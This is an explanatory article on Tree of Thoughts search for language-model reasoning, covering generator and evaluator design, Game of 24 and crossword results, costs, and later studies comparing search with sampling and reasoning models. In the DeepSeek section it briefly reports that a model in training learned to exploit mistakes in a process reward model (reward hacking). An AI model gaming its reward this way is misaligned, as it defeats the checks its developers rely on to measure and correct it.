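A state is the question x together with the thoughts written so far, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]. A search has to compare thoughts, so the developer must decide how long a thought is. It should be short enough for the model to produce several good and different ones, which rules out a whole book, and long enough for the model to judge whether it helps, which rules out a single token.

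The generator produces k candidate thoughts from a state, in one of two ways:

- Sample: run the same prompt k times and draw each z⁽ʲ⁾ independently from p(zᵢ₊₁ | s).
- Propose: ask for a list, so that the model writes z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾ one after another in a single output.

Independent sampling works well for long thoughts, such as paragraphs, because separate runs rarely produce the same one. For thoughts as short as one equation, separate runs would often repeat each other, but the model can avoid duplicates by writing the candidates in a list.

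The evaluator can also work in two ways. It can assign each state a value separately, using a number or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or it can compare several states and vote for the most promising. Voting suits qualities that are hard to score in isolation, such as whether a passage is coherent. With either method, the developer can run the evaluator several times and combine the results. According to Yao and colleagues, its judgments need only be roughly helpful.

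The last choice is the search algorithm. The paper's three test tasks each use a different combination.

| | Game of 24 | Creative writing | Mini crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thought | An equation | A writing plan | A word for one clue |
| Intermediate steps | 3 | 1 | 5 to 10 |
| Generator | Propose | Sample 5 | Propose |
| Evaluator | Value, 3 times per state | Vote, 5 times | Value, clue by clue |
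| Search | Breadth-first, keep 5 | Breadth-first, keep 1 | Depth-first, at most 100 steps |

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search advances several partial solutions together, one step at a time. With T steps and a breadth limit b, it runs as follows:

```
kept = [the question]
repeat T times:
    candidates = every state in kept, extended by each thought
                 the generator offers for it
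    score every candidate with the evaluator
    kept = the b candidates with the highest scores
write the answer from the highest-scoring state in kept
```

Depth-first search follows one line of thought until it finishes or looks hopeless, then goes back and tries another:

```
search(state, step):
    if step > T:
        record an answer written from state
        return
    for each thought the generator offers, most promising first:
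        new = state + thought
        if the evaluator's score for new is above the threshold:
            search(new, step + 1)
```

Backtracking happens when a call to search returns and the loop one level up moves on to its next thought. Skipping a state whose score is too low is called pruning because it also cuts off every state that could have grown from it.

Breadth-first search keeps the b highest-ranked states at each step, even if the evaluator has rejected them all. It never returns to a state it has dropped, so if b is 5 and the evaluator wrongly ranks the only state that leads to a solution sixth, the search fails.

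### The Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. A notebook hosted by Wolfram shows GPT-4 attempting 4, 9, 10 and 13 using a chain-of-thought prompt with one example. It began well with 13 − 9 = 4, which left 4, 4 and 10. Then it multiplied the two fours to get 16, added 10 to get 26, and wrongly concluded that the puzzle has no solution.

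Tree of Thoughts starts by prompting the model to list possible first steps. The table shows eight, with labels that a reasonable evaluator could give them.

| First step | Numbers left | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure | (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Sure | (13 − 9) × 6 = 24 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Sure | (9 − 3) × 4 = 24 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | Maybe | No quick solution, but the sizes look right |
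| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | Maybe | The same |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible | Quick attempts give 36, 16 and 10 |
| 9 × 13 = 117 | 4, 10, 117 | Impossible | Too big |
| 10 × 13 = 130 | 4, 9, 130 | Impossible | Too big |

With a breadth of 5, the search keeps the three states rated "sure" and the two rated "maybe", and prunes the rest. Neither "maybe" state can reach 24, but a few trial calculations wouldn't show that, and keeping them doesn't displace any "sure" state.

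At the second step, the generator receives only the numbers that are left. From 4, 4 and 10 it might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 4 = 16, which leaves 10 and 16. The evaluator labels the first pair "sure" because 4 × 6 = 24, and the second "impossible" because 10 and 16 make 26, 6, 160 or a fraction. GPT-4's single chain failed when it chose 4 × 4 = 16, but here the search prunes that branch and continues with 4 and 6. The third step is 4 × 6 = 24. A final prompt then turns the three equations into one expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

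Rogue Scholar (2025) gives the same labels for three of these first steps in an explanation of the method. The puzzle is a convenient illustration but would make a poor test, because the prompts contain its solution. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) reproduces the prompts from the original code. The chain-of-thought prompt includes 4, 9, 10 and 13 as a solved example, and the evaluator's examples label the numbers 4, 4 and 10 "sure".

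### How labels become scores

The code uses the word "likely" where the paper has "maybe". It samples three labels for each state and adds up their weights:

V(s) = w(label 1) + w(label 2) + w(label 3), with w = 20 for sure, 1 for likely and 0.001 for impossible

The top score is therefore 60. The weights are ad hoc, as Hugging Face remarks, and a single "sure" counts for a lot. A state rated "sure" once and "impossible" twice scores 20.002, compared with only 3 for a state rated "likely" three times. This helps keep good states whose solution the evaluator finds only occasionally, but one mistaken "sure" can also rank a dead end highly.

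Both effects appear in a run on the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8 that Hugging Face prints in full. The first step, 1 + 1 = 2, leaves 1, 2 and 8, which can reach 24 as (1 + 2) × 8. GPT-4 labeled this state once as sure, once as likely and once as impossible, so it scored 21.001 and the search kept it. Two steps later, three branches had each ended with the single number 6, which can't become 24 because there are no other numbers left to combine with it. They scored 0.003, 20.002 and 40.001. The search kept the two with the higher scores, and GPT-4 continued from them by making up new numbers, many of them apparently copied from the exemplar in its prompt. It also wrote a correct answer from one of the states that had scored 60, so here the errors wasted computation without losing the solution.

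One exemplar in the evaluator's prompt shows how useful the label "likely" can be. It contains two failed attempts to make 24 from 5, 6 and 6, then labels the numbers "likely", and they do make 24 as 5 × 6 − 6.

### The results on 100 games

Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them, and tested on games 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. The direct and chain-of-thought prompts each included five examples. "Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of 100 samples is right. In the refinement method, GPT-4 revised its answer up to ten times, and the researchers told it each time whether the equation was correct.

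| Method, GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer with refinement | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 1 | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 5 | 74% |

Self-consistency is a weak baseline on this task. When only 4% of chains are right, the right answer is seldom the most common one, and if a puzzle has several correct expressions, the votes for them are split. Voting is also unnecessary, because a few lines of code can check whether an equation uses the right numbers and equals 24. A developer could therefore sample 100 chains and keep one that passes the check, although the paper treats this best-of-100 method as an idealized comparison. Tree search scored 25 points higher than best of 100 and 70 points higher than a single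 chain.

The games varied widely in difficulty for GPT-4. If every chain had a 4% chance on every game, at least one of 100 chains would solve about 98% of the games (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). The actual figure was 49%, so GPT-4 must have had almost no chance on many games, and further sampling would have helped little with those. Tree search can help because it changes which first steps the model considers. About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation, often within the first three symbols, such as "4 + 9".

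Most of the improvement came from listing possible steps and judging them before committing, rather than from breadth. At a breadth of 1, the method keeps only the state it rates highest at each step and can't return to any other, yet the share of games solved still rose from 4% to 45%. Keeping five states added another 29 points.

These results come from one run on 100 games. In the notes to their code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the researchers report that a later run with breadth 5 solved 69%, and they attribute the difference to randomness in GPT-4's sampling. A lead of 20 points over the best of 100 chains is still large, but small differences between search methods on this benchmark are weak evidence that one is better.

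### Creative writing

For the writing task, the model receives four random sentences and has to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of those sentences. One set includes a sentence about handstands and a sentence about space smelling of seared steak. GPT-4 writes five plans, votes five times on which is best, writes five passages from the winning plan and votes again.

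GPT-4 also graded the results from 1 to 10, averaging five scores for each passage. Over 100 inputs, the average was 6.19 for direct prompting, 6.93 for a chain of thought that planned before writing, and 7.56 for Tree of Thoughts. Because the same model selected passages during the search, its grades could favor Tree of Thoughts. As a human check, some of the paper's authors compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each. They preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and found the other 38 pairs about equal.

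It is less clear that the tree search caused the improvement. It chose among five plans and then five passages, while the baselines submitted one passage each. Voting on five complete passages written by chain of thought would have separated the value of choosing from the value of planning in stages, but the paper has no such test. A simpler method in the paper scored slightly higher than the search. GPT-4 revised its direct answer up to five times, stopping once it judged the passage perfectly coherent, which raised the average score from 6.19 to 7.67. The same revision raised the Tree of Thoughts score from 7.56 to 7.91.

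### Crosswords, with and without pruning and backtracking

The crosswords are five-by-five grids with five across clues and five down. This task requires a deeper search than the others and is the only one that uses depth-first search. At each state, the program converts the words already in the grid into letter constraints for the remaining clues. GPT-4 proposes words to fill in next, with a confidence level for each, and the program combines five rounds of proposals into a ranked list. The evaluator then checks whether each remaining clue still has a possible answer. If it finds one that doesn't, the search prunes the state and backtracks.

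In the paper's example, the search has filled in "tasks", "motor" and "salon" as the first, second and fourth rows. The first column must then be a word meaning "to heap" that starts with "tm" and has "s" as its fourth letter. GPT-4 rates this as impossible, so the search abandons the state and tries another word.

Later words can't overwrite earlier ones, so the search can go at most ten words deep. After at most 100 search steps, the program submits the fullest grid it has reached. The researchers ran 20 puzzles and measured the share of correct letters, words and whole grids.

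| Method, GPT-4 | Letters | Words | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| With the best grid found, chosen by an oracle | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Removing backtracking hurt performance the most, lowering the share of correct words from 60% to 20%, which was only slightly better than chain of thought. Without backtracking, the model kept filling in the most promising clue and could overwrite earlier letters, but it couldn't return to an earlier grid. It also had at most 20 steps, compared with 100 for the full search, so the shorter run may explain some of the drop.

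Pruning had mixed effects. Without it, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%, because the search spent its steps on grids that could not be solved. But GPT-4 also pruned correct ones, for example when it mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". The search without pruning reached the correct grid in four puzzles, including three that the standard search never solved, but it submitted only one of the four grids.

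The oracle row shows that the standard search also reached correct grids it didn't submit. It found the correct grid in seven of the 20 puzzles but submitted it in only four, since the fullest grid isn't always the right one. Between them, the two versions found correct grids for ten puzzles. GPT-4 could therefore propose the right words for at least half of the set, and many of the failures came from abandoning or submitting the wrong grids.

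### Tasks chosen because GPT-4 failed them

Yao and colleagues say they chose tasks that were hard for GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. This is a sensible way to show that search can do something new, but the headline gains don't predict how much search would help on a typical task.

The two puzzles have features that favor search. They divide into short steps with few sensible options. A wrong early step can make the puzzle unsolvable, and GPT-4 often took one. Dead ends are usually quick to spot, for example when the remaining numbers are too big or no word fits a clue. Apart from vocabulary, the question contains everything needed to solve the puzzle, so the lack of tools does little harm. Creative writing shares fewer of these features, since a mediocre plan can still lead to a decent passage and later revision can repair it. Plain revision matched the search on that task.

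The same features make the puzzles easy for conventional software. A Game of 24 has at most 36 first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps, or 3,888 sequences in all, and a program can try every one almost instantly. Yao and colleagues note that specialized systems already solved crosswords too, but they aimed to test a general method.

In the paper's appendix, the researchers test a generic version of the method on two standard benchmarks that they had not chosen for being hard. GPT-4 writes five strategies, votes for one, writes five solutions based on it and votes again. On 100 questions from GSM8K, this scored 90%, compared with 86% for a single chain of thought. On 100 questions from StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts, it scored 83%, compared with 82%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out majority voting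 over several chains of thought, which was already known to improve scores on GSM8K. The researchers attribute the small gains to GPT-4 already being good at these tasks and to StrategyQA mostly testing knowledge, which search can't supply.

Search also depended on a capable model. With GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts solved 19% of Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 6% for direct prompting and 3% for chain of thought. With GPT-4, it solved 74%. A further experiment used one model to generate steps and the other to evaluate them.

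| Generator | Evaluator | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Replacing the generator with the weaker model lowered the score by 43 points, compared with 10 for replacing the evaluator. Proposing good steps was therefore the harder part of this puzzle, and using a cheaper evaluator would have been a reasonable way to save money. This probably doesn't hold for every task, since bad pruning lost solvable puzzles in the crosswords. Later studies have tested the two roles separately.

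### What a solved puzzle cost

The appendix also gives the cost of each game at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

| Method, GPT-4 | Tokens generated per game | Cost per game | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | $0.13 | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 6,700 | $0.47 | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 5 | 5,500 | $0.74 | 74% |

Tree search generated about 80 times as many tokens as a single chain, which averaged 67. It generated slightly fewer tokens than 100 chains but cost over 50% more, because each call to the evaluator processes a prompt full of examples.

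The appendix lists 1,400 prompt tokens and a cost of 74 cents per game for the search, but these figures are inconsistent. GPT-4 then cost 6 cents per 1,000 generated tokens and 3 cents per 1,000 prompt tokens, and the other two rows fit these prices. The search's generated text accounts for 33 of the 74 cents. The other 41 cents would pay for nearly 14,000 prompt tokens, so the listed figure is probably too low by a factor of ten. If so, the search processed and generated about 19,000 tokens per game, roughly twice the 8,900 for 100 chains. Counting only generated tokens therefore makes the search look more efficient than it was.

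Dividing cost by success rate gives about $1.00 per solved game for tree search, $0.96 for chains of thought and $0.39 for direct answers. Tree search was not cheaper for games that sampling could solve, but for more money it solved games that 100 samples had missed. Creative writing cost $0.32 per passage with tree search and $0.07 with a chain of thought.

Most of the model calls evaluate states. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the search covers about 70 nodes per game, with one call to generate each node and three to value it, for a total of 280. This overcounts the generation calls, because a single proposal call lists several steps at once. Three steps at breadth 5, plus a final answer from each surviving state, need only about 16 generation calls, compared with 210 evaluations.

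Some of this computation is avoidable. The original search runs through every step even after it has found a correct equation, and it keeps five candidates at each step even when most are hopeless. The researchers suggest stopping early and narrowing the breadth. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) also criticizes the breadth-first design because it can't stop when it reaches the target. Its own search method solved 81% of its Game of 24 puzzles with 15,300 tokens per game, fewer than Tree of Thoughts used, even though it took the better of two runs.

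## Deciding whether a task needs search

Tree search helps only if, at every step, the generator proposes an option that can still lead to a solution and the evaluator picks it. In 2024 two research groups measured these abilities separately and reached different conclusions about which matters more. Reasoning models have since learned to try alternatives and backtrack within a single chain of thought, so external search now has to improve on that too.

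### Three steps, five candidates each

Take an invented puzzle that needs three steps. At each step the generator proposes five candidates. Each has a one-in-four chance of being viable, meaning that a solution is still reachable from it. The search keeps one candidate per step. Let v be the chance that a candidate is viable, k the number of candidates, T the number of steps, and e the chance that the evaluator picks a viable candidate when there is one. Then

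P(search succeeds) = [(1 − (1 − v)ᵏ) · e]ᵀ

With v = 0.25 and k = 5, at least one candidate is viable at a given step 76% of the time. With e = 0.9, the search completes a single step 69% of the time and all three steps 32% of the time. With e = 0.6, it completes all three only 10% of the time. Even with a perfect evaluator, the search succeeds 44% of the time, because sometimes none of the five candidates at a step is viable.

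The alternative is to write five whole chains and run a perfect check on the final answers. One chain succeeds with probability vᵀ, or 1.6%, and at least one of five succeeds about 8% of the time. Both methods write 15 steps, so the search does better with either evaluator if we count only the steps written.

That count leaves out the compute used for evaluation. If judging a candidate takes as much compute as writing a step, the search uses as much as ten chains, which together succeed 15% of the time. Tree of Thoughts judged each candidate three times on the Game of 24. With three judgments per candidate, the search uses as much compute as 20 chains, which together succeed 27% of the time, and it needs an e of about 0.85 to match them.

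The example also assumes that candidates are independent, that v and e stay constant, and that an attempt can't recover from a bad step. Keeping several candidates per step, as Tree of Thoughts does, would help the search. Without the final check, the chains would do much worse because they would have to rely on a majority vote.

Search can also do worse than a single chain. Suppose a model gets the next step right 95% of the time when it proposes only one. If it must propose five different steps, it lists the right one along with four wrong ones, and the evaluator picks the right one 90% of the time. Over ten steps, the single chain succeeds 60% of the time and the search 35%.

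### Generators and evaluators of known accuracy

Qiqi Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, tested the step proposer and the step judge separately, each time replacing the other with a program whose accuracy they controlled. They knew the solutions to every puzzle, so the program could identify viable steps. In one set of runs, a model proposed steps and the program selected viable ones at a set rate between 20% and 100%. In the other, the program proposed steps and a model judged them. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B.

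The tasks were the Game of 24 and Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. The solver has to work out from the characters' statements which of them are lying. With three characters, the search has three steps with two options each.

Larger models were clearly better at proposing steps. All three models struggled to do so on the Game of 24, where fewer than a quarter of the first and second steps were viable. On Knights and Knaves, the 8B model's proposals were only slightly better than chance. The three models performed almost identically as evaluators on the Game of 24 and differed slightly on Knights and Knaves.

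The researchers also ran the search with real models in both roles. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Generator | Evaluator | Game of 24 | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None (chain of thought) | 1.6 | 17.7 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.3 | 20.5 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 1.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 70B | None (chain of thought) | 10.4 | 40.4 |
| Llama 70B | Gemma 2B | 10.8 | – |
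| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 33.4 | 52.0 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 33.8 | 52.0 |

With the 70B generator, an 8B evaluator did as well as one almost nine times its size, so Qiqi Chen and colleagues recommend pairing a large generator with a small evaluator. But with a 2B evaluator, nearly all of the gain on the Game of 24 disappeared. Ordinary code had also filtered out obviously invalid steps, such as those listing the wrong leftover numbers, leaving fewer errors for the evaluators to catch. This may have made the evaluators look more alike than they are.

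The Knights and Knaves results seem to contradict each other. With the controlled evaluator, tree search often did worse than chain of thought and did better only when the evaluator was highly accurate. With real evaluators, it did better every time. Compounding errors explain much of this. If a search picks the right option for each of three characters with probability p, it can solve at most p³ of the puzzles, which is 22% for p = 0.6 and 51% for p = 0.8. Chain of thought with the 70B model solved 40%. The search with real evaluators solved 52%, so it must have judged each character correctly about 80% of the time. Many of the controlled settings therefore used less accurate evaluators than these models actually are.

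### An evaluator that is right nine times in ten

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Ziru Chen and colleagues (2024) used CodeLlama-13B as the generator throughout and varied the evaluator. The main task was to turn questions into SQL database queries, on the Spider and Bird test sets. The model also wrote Python programs to solve GSM8K's word problems.

The baseline was re-ranking, in which the generator writes five complete programs and the evaluator picks one. This is a stronger baseline than a single chain because it uses the same evaluator as the search. The tree search built programs one clause or line at a time. It scored each partial program by having the generator complete it in several ways and taking the best score among the completions.

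The researchers first simulated evaluators of varying accuracy by checking each program's result against the correct one and reversing a set share of the scores. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less, and began to do better at around 90%. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking.

Real evaluators mostly fell short of that level. The researchers gave each one a correct and an incorrect program and counted how often it scored the correct one higher. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

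| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the program's output | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

In practice, an evaluator with 90% accuracy wasn't enough for tree search to beat re-ranking. On Spider, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator and access to the queries' output, tree search got 66.0% of queries right and re-ranking got 67.0%. Tree search had a statistically significant lead only with a perfect evaluator, at 76.2% to 71.0%. The 90% threshold came from a simulation and is best read as a rough minimum. The experiment also left out the most promising case for search, because GPT-4 Turbo, the only evaluator above 90% on mathematics, was too expensive to run in the full system.

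A small reasoning model didn't close the gap. Anjum (2025), in *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, repeated the Spider test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs). It picked the correct query in 51.3% of pairs, or 78.5% after a check that discarded queries that wouldn't run. CodeLlama-13B scored 58.4% and 80.0%. Letting the small model reason for more than 1,024 tokens improved its results by less than 0.4%. When the models chose among freshly generated queries, 56.0% of the small model's choices were correct, compared with 54.0% of CodeLlama-13B's, a difference of eight queries out of 400. The study tested only re-ranking, so it doesn't show how well a reasoning model would guide a tree search.

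### Why the two studies disagree

The formula for the invented puzzle shows that both groups can be right. When v = 0.25 and e = 0.9, doubling v raises the success rate from 32% to 66%, while making the evaluator perfect raises it only to 44%. But if the generator nearly always offers a viable step and e is 0.6, the search succeeds about 22% of the time. Improving the generator then adds almost nothing, while raising e to 0.9 increases the success rate to 73%.

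The Game of 24 is close to the first situation, because most proposed steps are dead ends. A step is also fairly easy to judge, as a few trial sums often show whether it can still lead to 24. A clause of an SQL query can't be judged this way, because an unfinished query has no result to inspect.

Some search methods also tolerate evaluator errors better than others. Qiqi Chen and colleagues kept the five best states at each step of the Game of 24, so a correct state survived even if the evaluator ranked it fifth. Ziru Chen and colleagues always extended the highest-scoring partial program and stopped at the first complete one, so when a wrong partial program scored high, the search rarely tried anything else. Re-ranking got 28 Spider queries right that tree search got wrong. The researchers traced 17 of these failures to the evaluator preferring a wrong program and the other 11 to the search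 stopping before it found a correct one.

Their experiments used only one generator, so they also couldn't have shown the effect of a better one. Qiqi Chen and colleagues compared search with direct and chain-of-thought prompting but not with re-ranking, so some of their gain may come simply from having an evaluator choose among alternatives.

### Backtracking inside one chain

A reasoning model can do much of the search without outside control code because it backtracks by itself. The Game of 24 shows how much difference this makes.

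| Model | Method | Tested by | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chain of thought | Parashar and colleagues | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Tree of Thoughts | Parashar and colleagues | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Chain of thought | *MDToC* | 9% |
| GPT-4o | Tree of Thoughts | *MDToC* | 88% |
| o1-mini | Plain prompt | Parashar and colleagues | 77% |
| o1 | Plain prompt | Parashar and colleagues | 73% |

Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, found that OpenAI's first reasoning models, given only the puzzle and the answer format, beat GPT-4o with tree search. In *MDToC* (2025), however, GPT-4o with tree search scored 88%, higher than either reasoning model. The two tree-search results differ by 26 points, which shows how much the implementation matters. Parashar and colleagues had GPT-4o rate states from 1 to 10 instead of labeling them sure,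 likely or impossible, and this may partly explain the difference. They paid about $60 for 100 games. They didn't run tree search on o1, so the results don't show whether an outside search would have helped it.

Tree search often hurt on planning tasks. In Blocksworld, the model must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. GPT-4o solved 41.5% of these problems with a majority vote over five chains and 12.4% with tree search, while o1 solved 99.2% with a plain prompt. With Llama 3.1 405B, tree search did well on short plans, but its benefit shrank beyond about four steps and it eventually did worse than chain of thought. Parashar and colleagues suggest that biases in the model's choices accumulate from step to step. Weak models did no better with search on the Game of 24. Llama 3.1 8B solved 6% of games with chain of thought, using 8,000 tokens for the whole test, and 1% with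 tree search, using 36 million.

Backtracking in a chain also often fails to find a solution. In *ToTRL* (2025), Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 47% and 61% on two variants of the Game of 24. A version trained on puzzles to explore alternatives as a tree did better on both.

*ARBOR* (2026) tracks which branches a model has opened, judged and closed in a long chain of reasoning, and finds that models lose track of them. Asked to make 24 from 1, 7, 8 and 12, a model reached 12 and 2, which multiply to 24, but started over with 12 − 8 = 4 without judging that branch. In another chain, given 1, 1, 1 and 8, the model found (1 + 1 + 1) × 8 and then kept rechecking it. An outside program easily avoids both errors because it stores a list of open states and stops at the first valid answer. *ARBOR* instead steers the model as it writes. For example, it discourages switching to a new idea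 only until the model has judged the current branch, so the model can still leave a dead end.

### One long attempt or many short ones

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) asked whether backtracking is a better use of compute than starting over. They trained two kinds of small model from scratch on two puzzles and compared them at equal compute. One kind learned from full records of a depth-first search, including the dead ends, and searched in one long output. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts, and a program checked whether any was right.

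Independent attempts did better than backtracking on Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a varying target number. The reverse was true on hard Sudoku grids, which start with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The number of steps probably explains much of this difference. A Countdown solution takes three operations, so a fresh attempt has a reasonable chance of success. In Sudoku, a model that never corrects itself has to fill about 60 cells without a mistake.

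The training data also limited the Countdown model, which copied the inefficient search in its examples. The model did about as well as independent attempts once the researchers shortened those examples by omitting a step it could apparently work out without writing down. Reinforcement learning helped the backtracking models discover better strategies. It also made the other models more accurate on a single attempt but reduced their gains from repeated attempts.

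These models had 17 million and 38 million parameters and were trained only on their puzzle, so we can't use the results to predict how a large reasoning model will behave. But the results show that backtracking doesn't always justify the extra tokens it uses, even when checking an answer is trivial.

### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards for correct final answers, after two more elaborate approaches had failed. *DeepSeek-R1* describes those two approaches in its section on unsuccessful attempts.

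DeepSeek tried a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of the reasoning. It had trouble defining what counts as one step in general reasoning and deciding whether a given step was correct. Labels from other models weren't reliable enough, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. The model in training also learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring (reward hacking), and fixing this meant retraining the scorer. DeepSeek found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra compute in large-scale training.

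The other was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo. It returns most often to branches that have worked out well and updates their scores after each visit. DeepSeek had the model mark its answers off into steps and searched over them using a value model, which estimates how promising a partial answer is. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers found and repeated the process, hoping that each round would improve the next search.

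DeepSeek's search ran into two problems. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, which tended to make it settle on mediocre answers. The value model was also hard to train. Because it guided every step of the search, its errors lowered the quality of the answers used next to train both it and the language model.

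DeepSeek gives no figures for these experiments and cautions that they don't prove the approaches can't work. The failure was also specific to training. DeepSeek says tree search can improve answers at run time if a good value model already exists, and could complement R1's own reasoning.

Later work found a use for tree search in training. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds it to reinforcement learning for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and calculates the value of each step from the rewards at the ends of the branches. It compares promising nodes across the whole tree instead of always starting again from the root. When a search produced several wrong solutions, training on the one the model was most confident in worked best, scoring 0.86 points higher than training on one chosen at random. The setting differs from DeepSeek's because the model was much smaller and had already learned to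 reason.

### Where an outside search still gains

An exact checker helps search most when it can reject partial solutions. If it can only check finished answers, it also improves repeated sampling, so search has to beat a stronger baseline. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7% with a majority vote, and at least one of its 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems. With a perfect final check, sampling would therefore have solved one more of the 30 problems than voting did. To do better than that, a tree search would have had to solve at least one of the three problems that all 64 attempts missed.

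Some tasks allow quick checks during the search. For example, a repeated digit in a Sudoku row rules out every grid that contains it. In the SQL experiments, CodeLlama-13B often picked queries that didn't run. Discarding those raised its accuracy on Spider pairs from 58.2% to 78.7%, and adding the results of the remaining queries to its input raised it to 83.6%. With a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B as the evaluator, these checks improved tree search from 56.0% to 67.5% and re-ranking from 61.5% to 70.3%. The checks helped tree search more, but re-ranking still scored higher and took about 16 seconds per query on Bird, compared with 266 for tree search.

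In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested three search methods on the Game of 24, replacing the model's judgments of whether 24 was still reachable with exact ones. All three methods solved more games, and their scores varied less from run to run. This confirms that evaluator errors had been preventing them from solving some games. Using an exact evaluator isn't practical, though, because a program that can tell whether 24 is still reachable can solve the puzzle itself.

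Search without an exact checker can still help a small model that doesn't reason at length. Potatmitis and colleagues ran ten methods on GPT-4.1 Nano, 30 times each, over six tasks including code, science questions and sonnets. The table also includes a newer small reasoning model given only a plain prompt. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
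| GPT-4.1 Nano, direct prompting | 0.13 | $0.0001 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, chain of thought | 0.28 | $0.0003 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 0.09 | $0.0021 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 0.41 | $0.0087 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, plain prompt | 0.45 | $0.0007 |

Breadth-first search beat chain of thought by 13 points at 29 times the cost, while depth-first search did worse than asking directly. The comparison may overstate the advantage of breadth-first search, because the default settings limited each output to 200 or 300 tokens on five of the six tasks, which restricts a single chain more than a search that makes many short calls. Switching to GPT-5.4 Nano gave a slightly higher score than the best tree search for about a twelfth of the price.

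A developer can estimate v and e before building a full search by taking a few dozen problems with known solutions, sampling the model's proposed next steps, and labeling each step by whether a solution is still reachable from it. If viable steps are rare, improving the generator should come first. If they are common but the evaluator misses them, adding a check that runs code or tests a rule would help more. If the model already takes the right step nearly every time, search can improve the results only slightly.

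## Comparing methods at equal token cost

Tree search, self-criticism and debate all make a model write far more than a single chain of thought does, and writing more raises accuracy by itself. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) measured this effect on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A single sampled chain averaged 297 tokens and was right 70.1% of the time, while a majority vote over 16 chains took 4,749 tokens and was right 80.9% of the time. Voting with eight times the tokens of a single chain gains about nine points, so a new method that uses the same number of tokens and gains five points is less accurate than voting over eight chains.

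### Measuring a method against a curve

Self-consistency works with any number of chains, so it gives a whole curve of accuracy against cost. A method earns its cost if it scores above that curve. Mirzaei made the comparison in four steps:

1. Run the method and count every token it generates, including critiques, messages between agents and checks that the user never sees.
2. Sample 16 ordinary chains of thought per question. To find out how a vote over N chains performs, draw N of the 16 at random, take the vote, and record whether it is right and how long those N chains are. Repeat this 200 times for each N.
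3. Find the curve's accuracy at the method's own average cost.
4. Subtract the curve's accuracy from the method's, question by question, and calculate an interval for the average difference.

The third step usually requires interpolation. If the method costs c tokens, and this falls between the costs of voting over N and M chains, the baseline is

A(c) = A_N + (A_M − A_N) · (c − c_N) / (c_M − c_N)

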